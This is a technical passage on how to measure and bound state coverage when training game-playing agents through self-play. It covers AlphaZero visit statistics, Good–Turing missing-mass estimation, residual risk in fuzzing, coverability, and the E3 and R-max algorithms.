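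The difficulty also depends on the choice of unit. *Coverage Games for Testing Nondeterministic Systems* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) showed that when every state is its own unit, deciding whether the system can keep coverage below a given level is only NP-complete. *Coverage Games* (2026) extends the theory to several agents that share a list of goals. The problem remains PSPACE-complete in general, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of goals is fixed.

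Self-play is an easier case because the developer controls both sides and can start a new game at any time. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that a tester with this much control can solve the problem in time polynomial in the number of states. Two cooperating players can reach any legal position, so the rules don't prevent self-play from covering the region, but the number of positions makes this hard in practice.

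The harder result matters when the developer does not control the opponent. An opponent who avoids certain positions can keep them out of the log however long the testing lasts, so a low count may not be the tester's fault.

### A count that fell as the agent improved

In *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Xu and Lieberherr (2019) measured coverage during self-play on a game small enough that every situation in it can be counted. The game comes from a puzzle about finding the highest rung of a ladder from which a jar can fall without breaking. One player chooses a rung to test, and the other decides whether the jar breaks. The first player wins by locating the rung before running out of jars or tests. They used a ladder of 128 rungs, seven jars and seven tests, for which the winning strategy is to halve the remaining ladder each time.

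This game has 4,257 possible states. In each round of training, an AlphaZero-style program played 100 games against itself, and the researchers recorded the average number of states it visited per game. This average peaked at roughly 1,500, or 35 percent of the possible states. It fell once the program had learned the game, with occasional rebounds that the researchers attributed to exploration.

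A game with seven tests can't pass through 1,500 states, so the count must include states that the program only examined during its search. The count is also an average per game. The program may have examined different states in different games, so the total over all of training may have been much higher than 35 percent. For these reasons, the figure can't be compared with a count of the distinct positions in the training data.

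Xu and Lieberherr interpret the fall as *pruning*, meaning that the program had learned which moves were irrelevant and stopped examining them. This is plausible, since a good player should need to examine fewer positions than a beginner, and by the end the first player's moves were all correct according to the known solution.

But the count would also fall if the program had stopped exploring too early. Once the first player plays perfectly, the second loses whatever it does, so training doesn't favor any of its answers over the others. Xu and Lieberherr acknowledge that this losing side is not guaranteed to play perfectly. Their argument that the winning side must be perfect, because its opponent would otherwise find the weakness, holds only if the opponent keeps trying different answers. If the opponent settles on a few, the first player may no longer respond correctly to the rest, even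 though it still wins every game they play.

To tell the two explanations apart, a developer has to test the current agent from the positions that dropped out of the log. If it still plays correctly from them, the pruning did no harm. If it doesn't, and an opponent can bring those positions about, training stopped visiting them too soon.

### Why most positions are rare

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often AlphaZero agents visited each board position in four games: Connect Four, Checkers, Pentago (a five-in-a-row game with rotating quadrants) and Oware (a game of sowing and capturing seeds). They sorted the positions from most to least frequent. The frequency S of the position at rank n approximately followed a power law:

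S(n) ∝ 1/n^α

The exponent α was about 0.8 to 1.0 for most agents, and its average in each of the four games was between 0.75 and 1.05. With an exponent of 1, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one.

A simple model explains most of this. Suppose every turn of a game offers b moves, the players choose at random, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After t turns there are bᵗ possible positions, and each occurs on average in one game out of bᵗ. When all positions are ranked by frequency, these come after those from earlier turns, so their ranks are also roughly bᵗ. Frequency is therefore roughly inversely proportional to rank. In this model frequency drops in a step at each turn, but real rules and learned policies smooth the steps into a curve.

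Random play also produces a power law, so finding one in the log is not evidence that training went well or badly. Human games follow a similar law, with a few very popular openings and a long tail of rare ones. A power law does mean that most of the positions in a count of distinct positions occurred only a few times. In Neumann and Gros's data, most distinct positions appeared only once, which suggests that many others were missed by chance.

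Neumann and Gros then compared frequency with accuracy. For each position, they measured error as the squared difference between the network's estimate of the result and the true result from a Connect Four solver. This error tended to increase as positions became rarer, even though the rare positions were easier by conventional standards. They came later in the game and left less to calculate, and the time the solver needed fell exponentially with rank. The agents were thus more accurate on hard positions they saw often than on easy ones they saw rarely.

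There is good reason to report how often training visited each position, and not only whether it did, because a single visit to an easy endgame may teach the network very little. But the error curves leave out positions that appeared only once, so they don't describe most of the distinct positions in the data. Networks also generalise, so training on one position can affect how the network handles others.

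### Frequent positions that don't matter much

In Oware and Checkers, many of the most frequent positions come near the end of the game, when captures have left only a few pieces that can be arranged in few ways. Two kings on a Checkers board, for example, can stand in only 992 ways, so different games often end in the same positions. In Oware, almost all of the hundred most frequent positions were openings, but among those ranked just below them, more than 80 percent were late positions.

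Larger networks usually play better, but in these two games playing strength rose with network size only up to a point and then fell. Neumann and Gros looked for the cause in Oware, where the pattern was clearest. The larger networks predicted late positions more accurately than the smaller ones, but openings less accurately. The loss matters more than the gain, because a search can often find the right move late in the game, when the board is nearly empty, even with poor guidance, whereas a mistake in the opening affects the whole game.

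The largest Oware network's error on openings fell at first, then leveled off and eventually rose, while its error on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that this happens because the results of late positions are nearly fixed, whereas the results of openings change as the players improve. A network that has fitted many stable endings may have trouble relearning the openings.

They present this as a hypothesis, and removing all the late turns from the training data did not solve the problem. Still, the forgetting shows that a cumulative count can mislead, because every visit to an opening stays in the log even after the network has lost what it learned there.

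### Changing which positions occur

The *temperature* of move selection is the easiest setting to change. AlphaZero plays move a with probability proportional to N(a)^(1/T), where N(a) is the number of times the search tried the move and T is the temperature. Suppose the search tried one move 80 times and another 20 times. At T = 1, the program plays the second move in 20 percent of games. At T = 0.5, the share drops to about 6 percent, and at T = 0.1 to about one in a million.

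When Neumann and Gros lowered the temperature of trained Connect Four agents, the agents visited fewer distinct positions. Below T = 0.05, games that they played repeatedly accounted for 75 to 90 percent of all visits. Raising the temperature to about T = 0.5 added variety without reducing the agents' chance of playing a best move, which fell only at higher temperatures. These agents had finished training, though, so the threshold may be different for an agent that is still learning.

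Another option is to start games from stored positions. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, introduced Go-Exploit, a version of AlphaZero that does this. It keeps an archive of earlier positions and begins most games from one of them, chosen at random. Two variants store positions that occurred in games, and two store positions that the program only examined while searching. In the best settings, at most one game in ten deliberately began from the normal starting position.

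All four variants visited more distinct positions in total than AlphaZero, especially late in the game, but AlphaZero visited more early positions. In Connect Four, AlphaZero's gains in distinct positions slowed abruptly after the tenth move, when it stopped choosing moves at random. At the end of training, the variants scored 59 to 64 percent against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 64 to 67 percent in 9×9 Go.

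The Go-Exploit variants also predicted results more accurately than AlphaZero in games from the normal starting position. In Connect Four, their average squared error was between 0.151 and 0.170, compared with 0.196 for AlphaZero. AlphaZero had trained only on games from that position, so this suggests that what Go-Exploit learned from games starting elsewhere also helped it there.

Trudeau and Bowling offer two possible explanations for the improvement besides wider coverage. First, a game produces only one result to learn from, however many positions it contains. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit completed more than 323 Connect Four games per training step, compared with 147 for AlphaZero. Second, most of the variants worked best with less randomness in their moves, so they learned from stronger play. Moreover, Go-Exploit's advantage was larger in Go than in Connect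 Four, even though AlphaZero explored late positions better in Go. Separating these causes would require varying the starting positions while keeping the number of results and the amount of randomness fixed.

Later designs choose their starting positions more selectively. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that begins half its games after zero to eight random moves. Most of its other games begin from an archived position where the search had found a few plausible moves, and the program plays one that the original game did not try.

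Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, choose positions that the agent misjudged. For a game that ends at time T with result z, they define the *regret* of the position at time t as

R(sₜ) = [1/(T − t)] Σ (V(sᵢ) − z)²

where the sum runs from t to the end of the game and V(sᵢ) is the search's estimate for the move it chose. If the agent expects to win (V = 0.8) until shortly before it loses (z = −1), the squared difference is 3.24 for most of the game and the regret is high. An additional network learns to rank positions by regret, including positions that appeared only in the search. The program keeps the worst in a buffer of 100 positions, starts half of its games from there, and updates each position's regret after replaying it.

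Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, the regret method finished an average of 77 Elo points ahead of AlphaZero, or an expected score of about 61 percent. It finished 89 points ahead of Go-Exploit, whose early lead over AlphaZero had mostly disappeared or reversed. Further training with the regret method also raised a strong Go model's score against KataGo, a leading open-source program, from 69.3 to 78.2 percent, while further training with AlphaZero or Go-Exploit made no meaningful progress.

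The agent could win from one of the stored Go positions only by forming a *seki*, a standoff in which neither player can safely capture the other's stones. Its win rate from that position rose from 47 percent to over 90 percent in a few rounds of training. From another position with the same pattern, its win rate rose from 47 to 85 percent, so the agent had learned something more general than the answer to one position.

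These gains are not evidence of wider coverage, because Tsai and colleagues measured playing strength and regret, not the number of distinct positions visited. An agent can become much stronger by practising positions it already reaches and gets wrong. Returning repeatedly to 100 difficult positions may even concentrate visits more than Go-Exploit does.

Regret also depends on the results of the agent's own games. When both copies make the same mistake, as with the group of stones that neither attacks, the game ends as they predicted, so the regret is close to zero and the position never enters the buffer.

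## Estimating how much remains unseen

A log of visited positions doesn't tell a developer how often the agent will leave it. The next game might stay within the log or reach something new by move ten. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next sample is something not yet seen:

M = Σ p(x), summed over every position x that is absent from the sample

where p(x) is the probability of drawing position x. This is different from the share of positions that training never visited. An agent that has visited a tiny fraction of all chess positions can still have a small missing mass, if the others almost never occur in its games.

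A developer can't add up the probabilities of unseen positions, because nobody knows them. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the total without them while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts this history.

### The Good–Turing estimator

The *Good–Turing estimator* of the missing mass is

M̂ = Φ₁ / n

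where Φ₁ is the number of positions that occur exactly once in the sample and n is the sample size. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain it as a leave-one-out test. Take one position per game, set one game aside, and check whether its position occurs in any of the others. If it doesn't, that game would have been a discovery had it come last. Doing this for every game gives the share that would have been discoveries, and these are exactly the games whose position occurs once.

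Because each test compares one game with the other n − 1, the estimator is right on average for a sample one game smaller. A position with probability p is absent from n games with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected missing mass is therefore Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ, while the expected estimate is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is slightly larger. The difference is at most 1/n, or 0.001 percentage points for 100,000 games.

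Chance causes larger errors. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2013), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, give a bound that holds for any distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

M ≤ Φ₁/n + (1 + √2) √(ln(4/δ)/n)

For 100,000 games and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 1.6 percentage points.

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that for large samples the Good–Turing estimator's mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n, where n is the number of games. For 100,000 games, that means a typical error of no more than 0.25 percentage points. They also proved that no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below 0.25/n. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a genetic algorithm to search for better estimators and reduced the mean squared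 error to roughly 80 percent of Good–Turing's. That makes the typical error only about a tenth smaller, so a developer who wants more precision mainly needs more games.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer stops an agent's learning and has it play 100,000 games against itself with its usual randomness. The developer records the position after move 5 of each game and, separately, the position after move 20. The counts in the first two rows of this table are invented for illustration, and the other rows are calculated from them.

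| | Move 5 | Move 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that occur once | 300 | 62,000 |
| Positions that occur twice | 150 | 1,500 |
| Estimated missing mass | 0.3% | 62% |
| Typical error (percentage points) | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Upper limit, 95% confidence, any distribution | 1.9% | 63.6% |
| Estimated share of new games in positions seen at most once | 0.6% | 65% |

At move 5, about 3 in 1,000 new games would reach an unseen position, compared with 620 in 1,000 at move 20. A formula by Rajaraman and colleagues gives the typical error from the numbers of positions seen once and twice. For developers who need more than one visit to count a position as covered, the last row adds 2Φ₂/n to the missing mass, where Φ₂ is the number of positions seen twice.

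More games would soon bring down the figure for move 5, but perhaps not the one for move 20. When visits follow a power law, as Neumann and Gros found, much of the probability belongs to positions that are each very rare. In *NOVA*, a theoretical paper on systems that learn from their own output, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) show that if the position at rank j has a probability proportional to 1/j^α, with α greater than 1, the number of distinct positions seen in n games grows in proportion to n^(1/α). The missing mass is the rate at which new games add new positions, so it shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α − 1).

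| Exponent α | Missing mass after ten times as many games | Games needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% of its earlier value | 4 times as many |
| 1.25 | 63% | 32 times as many |
| 1.05 | 90% | 2 million times as many |

A power law with an exponent of 1.05 would give a missing mass of about 63 percent after 100,000 games, close to the 62 percent imagined for move 20. With that exponent, the 62 percent would fall only to about 46 percent after 44 million games, the number AlphaZero played in chess. Most of the exponents that Neumann and Gros measured were even lower. An exponent of 1 or less is possible only if the number of positions is finite, and the missing mass then remains substantial until the number of games approaches the number of positions.

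### Deciding when to stop

To use the estimate as a stopping rule, the developer chooses a unit of counting and a threshold, samples games from the frozen agent, and stops when the estimate's upper confidence limit falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 2 percent, the example passes at move 5 but fails at move 20. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar policy of ending a software test when it covers new code too slowly, for instance fewer than ten new program branches in 15 minutes.

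Passing means that more games from this agent would add few new positions at that depth. The agent could still reach new positions with more randomness or different starting positions, so passing is not a reason to stop improving it.

The general bound is impractical for strict thresholds. Even if no position occurs exactly once, the margin alone requires about 255,000 games for a threshold of 1 percent and 25 million for 0.1 percent. A method that needs fewer games is to fix the list of positions already seen, play fresh games, and count how many reach a position not on the list. If 30 of 10,000 games do, the missing mass is about 0.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.43 percent.

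If no fresh game contains a position outside the list, the developer can use the *rule of three*: when an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This bound is the probability p at which n trials would still have a 5 percent chance of producing no event. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three thousand fresh games without a new position are therefore enough for a threshold of 0.1 percent.

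A developer who checks after every batch and stops at the first pass has several chances to pass by luck. To allow for this, the developer can fix the number of checks in advance and require a higher confidence level for each. With ten checks at 99.5 percent confidence, the 3 in the rule of three rises to about 5.3.

Medical researchers use the rule of three to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial, and developers can apply it to an agent's failures. If an agent plays 100,000 independent games without a recognised failure, its failure rate in such games is below 0.003 percent with 95 percent confidence. This bound covers failures in both familiar and unfamiliar positions, whereas the missing mass measures only unfamiliarity.

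Unlike estimates of the missing mass, the rule of three depends on noticing failures when they happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. In self-play, a mistake that both copies share goes unnoticed unless a solver or a stronger player checks the games.

The rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety. For a game-playing agent, the subgroup might be a type of endgame. If only 300 of the 100,000 games reached that endgame, the limit on the failure rate there is 1 percent, compared with 0.003 percent across all the games.

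Very small estimates need particular caution. If only one position in 100,000 games occurs once, the estimate is 0.001 percent, but the true value could easily be several times larger. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that without assumptions about the distribution, no method can learn the missing mass to within a given percentage of its true value. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reaches the same conclusion and also studies heavy-tailed distributions, where many rare items share much of the probability. When the distribution follows a power law, the missing mass stays high but is easier to estimate.

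### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers face a similar problem when they use *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for errors. If a week of fuzzing finds none, the program may still have bugs. The *residual risk* is the probability that the next input reveals a bug when none has appeared so far.

Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from how many they have seen only once, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this method to software testing. It treats each kind of program behaviour, such as the path an input takes through the code, as a species. Because an undiscovered bug counts as an undiscovered species, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of finding a new species also serves as an upper limit on the probability of finding a new bug. The argument carries over to games only if the developer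 can recognise the agent's mistakes and counts each kind as a separate species, because otherwise a mistake in a familiar position adds nothing to the estimate.

One run of a program usually covers many pieces of code, just as one game contains many positions. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows how this can distort the estimate. In its made-up example, the hundredth run enters a long stretch of code for the first time. The number of pieces covered exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 runs gives an impossible probability of more than 10. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3 percent.

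They tested both methods on eight real programs, fuzzing each program 20 times for 24 hours. For the database program SQLite, the probability of covering new code fell below one in a thousand after about 6 minutes. The method that counts runs detected this after 7 minutes, while the method that counts pieces of code took almost 6 hours. In a separate test on four programs with bugs, even the better method overestimated the probability of finding a new bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, so its estimate was a safe but very loose upper limit.

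For self-play, the same method would measure the share of games that contain at least one position found in no other game. Almost every long game of chess or Go eventually reaches such a position, so the result would be close to 100 percent. A developer would have to use a coarser unit than the exact position or look at one stage of the game at a time, as in the worked example.

Those tests generated every input in the same way. Many popular fuzzers instead save any input that reaches new code and modify it to produce further inputs. In Böhme's 2018 experiments with a fuzzer of this kind, which ran for a total of 8.2 months on six programs, the estimator's bias shrank as the number of inputs grew. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimators substantially understate the risk. Each saved input makes nearby errors easier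 to reach, so the probability of finding a particular error rises during the test, while the estimate still reflects the earlier, lower probability. An engineer who trusts the estimate may stop a test that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

Correcting for this is difficult. Lee and Böhme tried an estimator that counts only pieces of code seen once since the fuzzer last saved an input, and its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 for every program. Estimators that treat each saved input separately gave estimates that were too high, typically by a factor of 30 to 70. Self-play programs such as Go-Exploit that restart games from archived positions resemble these fuzzers, because every new entry in the archive changes which positions the next games will reach.

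### Positions from the same game

The worked example uses one position per game because the bound requires independent samples. Positions from the same game are not independent, because once a game reaches a new position, nearly all its later positions are new too. Sixty positions from one game therefore provide much less information than one position from each of 60 games. Recording 60 positions from each of the 100,000 games would produce six million samples, and treating them as independent would wrongly shrink the margin from 1.6 to 0.2 percentage points.

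The problem is worse when the agent stays in the same unit for many steps, as a car does when the units are large cells on a map. Pananjady and colleagues analyse a process that usually stays in its current state and occasionally jumps to a random one. Suppose there are a million equally likely states and the process jumps on 1 percent of its steps. In 100,000 steps it visits only about 1,000 states, so the missing mass is 99.9 percent. It stays in most of them for many steps, so only about ten states appear exactly once, and Good–Turing estimates a missing mass of 0.01 percent.

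The WingIt correction leaves out a window of steps around each sample instead of the sample alone. The sampled state counts as a discovery if it never occurs outside the window. In the example, a window extending 1,000 steps each way would contain almost every visit to a given state, so the estimate would be close to the true value.

The right window depends on the *mixing time*, which is roughly how many steps it takes before the state of the process barely depends on where it started. WingIt's mean squared error is on the order of the mixing time divided by n, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the mixing time is 1,000 steps, a million steps give about as accurate an estimate as 1,000 independent samples. The developer often doesn't know the mixing time, and a window that is too short makes the estimate too low.

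For an agent that plays separate games, the natural window is a whole game. The developer counts the units that occur in only one game, even if they occur many times in that game, and calculates the margin of error from the number of games.

### When the policy changes

Good–Turing also assumes that every sample comes from the same distribution, but an agent's policy changes throughout training. If a developer combines all the training games, many of the positions seen once will come from early versions that played almost at random. The resulting estimate doesn't describe the current agent or any other single version.

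Avestimehr and colleagues stress that Good–Turing, applied to one batch of games from the current agent, estimates what that batch missed under the current policy, not what the whole training process has failed to discover. Suppose training has collapsed and the agent plays the same game every time. After two games, no position has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero. That estimate is correct, since the next game will contain nothing new, but the agent has seen almost nothing of the game it is supposed to master.

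In their model, such a collapse can happen gradually. In each round, the system raises the probability of items it has already accepted. If a known item gains an advantage of at least c over an undiscovered one in every round, the undiscovered item's probability relative to the known one shrinks by a factor of at least e^c per round. With c = 0.1, this relative probability falls to less than 1/20,000 of its original value after 100 rounds. The probabilities shrink so fast that the item may never appear, however long training continues.

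The model avoids this if every update also pulls the policy back towards a fixed distribution that gives every item some probability. AlphaGo Zero's random noise at the root of the search has a similar purpose.

The developer can compare the current agent with its own training by freezing it, playing fresh games, and looking up their positions in the full training log. The share of games that reach a position not in the log is a valid estimate of how often the current agent does this. It is valid even though many policies produced the log, because the fresh games all come from one policy.

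### Opponents outside the sample

The 0.3 percent in the worked example is the probability that two copies of the frozen agent reach an unseen position at move 5. It doesn't apply to games against other opponents. Suppose the agent rates one reply to its most common opening so low that the reply occurs in only one self-play game in a million. A sample of 100,000 games will probably not contain it, and its absence adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the missing mass. But an opponent who likes the reply can put the agent in an unseen position whenever it plays that opening.

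The estimate applies to another opponent only if the developer can put an upper bound on how many times more often that opponent reaches each position than self-play does. Here that ratio could be as high as a million, which is far too large for a useful guarantee.

A developer can instead sample games against the opponents the agent is likely to meet, such as players on a public server, and estimate the missing mass for those games. But an opponent looking for weaknesses can find one position that the agent misplays and steer towards it in every later game, so their games won't resemble a random sample of that group's games.

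## Testing whether the data suffice for learning

How well the missing mass applies to another opponent depends on how much more often play against that opponent reaches each position than training did. Learning theorists measure this as a ratio and have proved how much data an algorithm needs for a given ratio.

### The coverage coefficient

Let q(s) be the probability that a training game is in position s after a given number of moves, and d_π(s) the same probability when the policy π plays. In a two-player game, π stands for the policies of both sides. The *coverage coefficient* of π is the largest ratio between the two, over all positions and all stages of the game:

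C(π) = max over s of d_π(s) / q(s)

If π reaches some endgame in one game out of 100 and training reaches it in one out of 10,000, the coefficient is at least 100. If π reaches a position that training can't produce, it is infinite. The coefficient for all policies is the largest value that any policy under consideration gives:

C_all = max over π of C(π)

Many papers call these quantities *concentrability* and usually define them over combinations of position and action. The examples below use positions alone to keep the numbers simple.

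*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) shows how C_all limits the number of samples needed by *fitted Q-iteration*, a standard algorithm that learns from recorded data. The algorithm repeatedly fits a function that predicts the result of each action, using its own predictions for the next position as targets. The number of samples it needs to come within ε of the best policy is polynomial in C_all, the length of the game, 1/ε and the logarithm of the number of functions it chooses from, and doesn't depend directly on the number of positions in the game.

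A rough pattern fits most results of this kind, according to Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*:

samples ≈ coverage × complexity × (a power of the game's length) × log(1/δ) / ε²

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and complexity measures how rich the game or the set of functions is. If the coverage factor is C itself, a coefficient ten times as large requires ten times as much data, and halving ε requires four times as much. Steier offers the pattern as an aid to reading the literature, not as a theorem. Some bounds grow with a higher power of C.

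Good coverage alone is not enough. The guarantee for fitted Q-iteration also assumes *Bellman completeness*, meaning the set of functions can represent every target the algorithm might generate from them. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) tabulates which combinations of assumptions suffice. If the data cover all policies well and the functions can represent every policy's true value but are not complete, learning can fail when the data consist of separate moves but succeeds when they consist of whole games. This result favours self-play, which records whole games, although a developer can't easily verify either assumption about the functions for a neural network.

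### From the training data to another opponent

The coefficient connects the missing mass to the opponents that the agent will face. Let U be the set of unseen positions at some stage of the game, and M the missing mass there. If an opponent's games visit no position more than C times as often as the training games do, then

P(the opponent reaches U) = Σ d(s) ≤ Σ C · q(s) = C · M

where both sums run over the positions in U. In the worked example, the estimated missing mass at move 5 was 0.003, and its upper limit at 95 percent confidence was 0.019.

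| C | Limit if the missing mass is 0.003 | Limit if the missing mass is 0.019 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% |
| 100 | 30% | No information |
| 1,000 | No information | No information |

The bound gives no information once it exceeds 100 percent. To get a bound of at most 1 percent when C is 1,000, a developer would need a missing mass of at most 0.00001. By the rule of three, showing that the missing mass is this low takes 300,000 fresh games with no new positions.

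The same inequality holds if U is the set of positions that the agent misjudges. If C is 50, an agent that misjudges one in 1,000 training positions misjudges at most 5 percent of an opponent's positions.

A developer can sometimes design self-play to limit C. If self-play gives every legal move a probability of at least r, an opponent can make any particular move at most 1/r times as often as self-play does. After k moves by the opponent, C is therefore at most (1/r)ᵏ, if the agent plays as it did in training.

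In Connect Four, which has at most seven legal moves per turn, r could be 10 percent. After move 5, an opponent who went second has made two moves, so C is at most 100 and the bound is 30 percent. An opponent who went first has made three, so C could be 1,000 and the bound gives no information, so this method works only for the first few moves.

### Coverability

A high coefficient may mean that the data are poor, or that no data could do better. Xie and colleagues separate these possibilities with *coverability*, the smallest coefficient for all policies that any single data distribution could achieve:

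C_cov = min over q of max over π of C(π)

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise interprets it as the best concentrability that any recorded dataset could have.

In a game where the agent turns left or right ten times and every sequence of turns leads to a different final position, the positions form a binary tree with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. For each leaf, some policy always reaches it. The probabilities in a data distribution add up to 1, so at least one leaf has a probability of 1/1,024 or less, and the policy that always reaches that leaf has a coefficient of at least 1,024. Spreading the data evenly over the leaves makes the largest coefficient exactly 1,024, so the coverability is 1,024.

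Xie and colleagues proved a formula that makes other cases easy to calculate. Each position has a reach probability, which is the highest probability with which any policy can reach it. C_cov is the largest sum of these probabilities over all the positions at a single stage of the game. A distribution q proportional to the reach probabilities achieves this value. No distribution can achieve a smaller one, because C · q(s) must be at least as large as the reach probability of each position s, and the q(s) add up to 1, so C must be at least the sum of the reach probabilities.

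| Version of the game | Final positions | Coverability |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence has its own leaf | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Only the number of right turns matters | 11 | 11 |
| Each turn goes the chosen way 60% of the time | 1,024 | 6.2 |
| Each leaf appears against one of 1,000 random backgrounds | 1,024,000 | 1,024 |

In the second version, many sequences share a final position, so a visit by one policy is useful to others. In the third, chance makes all policies overlap in the positions they reach. The best policy for reaching a given leaf succeeds with probability 0.6¹⁰, and summing this over the 1,024 leaves gives a coverability of 6.2. The fourth version has a thousand times as many positions as the first but the same coverability, because no policy can influence the background. Xie and colleagues proved more generally that neither richer observations nor irrelevant random events increase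 coverability.

A dataset can be poor even when coverability is low. In the second version, random play turns right ten times in only one game out of 1,024, so the coefficient for that data is still 1,024. A better distribution would lower it to 11.

An agent that gathers its own data can benefit from low coverability without knowing the ideal distribution. Xie and colleagues proved this for GOLF, an algorithm that keeps every value function consistent with its data and follows the most optimistic one. After T games, the average shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of

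H · √(C_cov · log|F| / T)

where H is the length of the game, |F| is the number of value functions, and smaller logarithmic factors are left out. By this bound, lowering the coverability from 1,024 to 11 reduces the number of games needed by a factor of 93.

The proof treats each position as fully unfamiliar until the agent's policies have visited it often enough relative to the ideal distribution. The total error from these early visits is at most 2C_cov at each stage, however many positions there are. Once the policies have visited a position often enough, earlier data limit the error there.

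This guarantee also assumes completeness. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) proved that learners with a set of candidate policies but no value functions can need a number of samples exponential in the length of the game, even if coverability is a small constant.

In Go, coverability is enormous if both sides may use any policy. Go has no element of chance, so for each possible position, some pair of policies reaches it every time. Coverability is therefore at least the number of positions possible at any one stage. After four moves there are about 4.2 billion arrangements of the stones, or about 500 million if rotations and reflections count as the same, whereas AlphaZero trained on 21 million games. Che makes a similar point about Go: some policy can reach nearly every combination of position and move, so even uniform data would have a coefficient that grows with the number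 of positions.

### The known-set criterion

The criterion that comes closest to showing that an agent has seen enough is more than twenty years old. It comes from Explicit Explore or Exploit, or E³, an algorithm by Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. For a single agent without an opponent, it works as follows:

1. In a position that is not yet known, take the action tried least often there.
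2. Mark a position as known once the agent has tried every action in it enough times to estimate where each one leads.
3. Build a model of the known positions, and replace everything else with a single exit state that pays nothing.
4. Compute the policy with the best result in this model.
5. Compute the policy most likely to reach the exit, by rewarding the exit and nothing else.

Let p be the probability that the policy from step 5 leaves the known set during a game. If results range from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, the policy from step 4 is within p of optimal, apart from errors in the estimated model.

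The true optimal policy's games either stay in the known set or leave it. Those that leave have a total probability of at most p, so they contribute at most p to the average result. The rest of the result comes from games inside the known set, where the model and the real game agree, so the best policy in the model must achieve at least that much in the model. Its result in the real game can be no worse, because every exit is a loss in the model. If p is 0.01, the agent gives up at most one win in 100 games on average.

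p limits how often any policy can leave the known set, including the optimal one, so the argument doesn't require knowing which policy is optimal. Computing p takes a number of operations proportional to N²T, where N is the number of known positions and T is the number of steps.

The missing mass can be tiny when p is large. If the agent knows all but one of the 1,024 leaves in the binary tree, random play reaches the unknown leaf in about 0.1 percent of games. But a policy can reach that leaf every time, so p is 1. The criterion correctly gives no guarantee, because the best result might be at that leaf.

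The criterion also depends on accurate estimates. Kearns and Singh proved that if the estimated transition probabilities are close enough to the true ones, every policy has nearly the same result in the model as in the real game. The required accuracy determines how many visits a position needs before it counts as known.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) simplified the method. The agent assumes that any action it doesn't know well leads to the highest possible reward, and it always follows the best policy under this optimistic model. If that policy stays in the known set, it is near-optimal, because leaving would not have been better even with the highest possible reward assumed elsewhere. If the policy leaves the known set, the agent learns more about the actions it didn't know well.

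R-max therefore requires only one policy to stay within the known states, just as a first player with a winning strategy in Connect Four can ignore the other openings.

### Known sets with an opponent

Brafman and Tennenholtz designed R-max for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent records each combination of its own action and the opponent's, and computes the policy with the best guaranteed result in the optimistic model. If the opponent keeps the game among known combinations, the model is accurate and the agent earns close to the equilibrium value or more. If the opponent lets the game reach an unknown combination, the agent gains information. With rewards between 0 and 1, either the agent's average reward is within α of the best guaranteed value, or the game reaches an unknown combination with probability at least α.

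But the agent can't tell in advance which of these will happen, because that depends on the opponent. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that this makes it harder to bound the probability of leaving the known set, and that an opponent may keep some combinations unknown forever. The agent then does well against this opponent, but a later opponent may play the combinations the agent has never seen.

Running R-max on both sides doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that R-max's guarantee doesn't imply one for self-play, because it compares the agent's results only with the equilibrium value. If two copies always play rock in rock-paper-scissors, both get the equilibrium value, yet both are as exploitable as possible.

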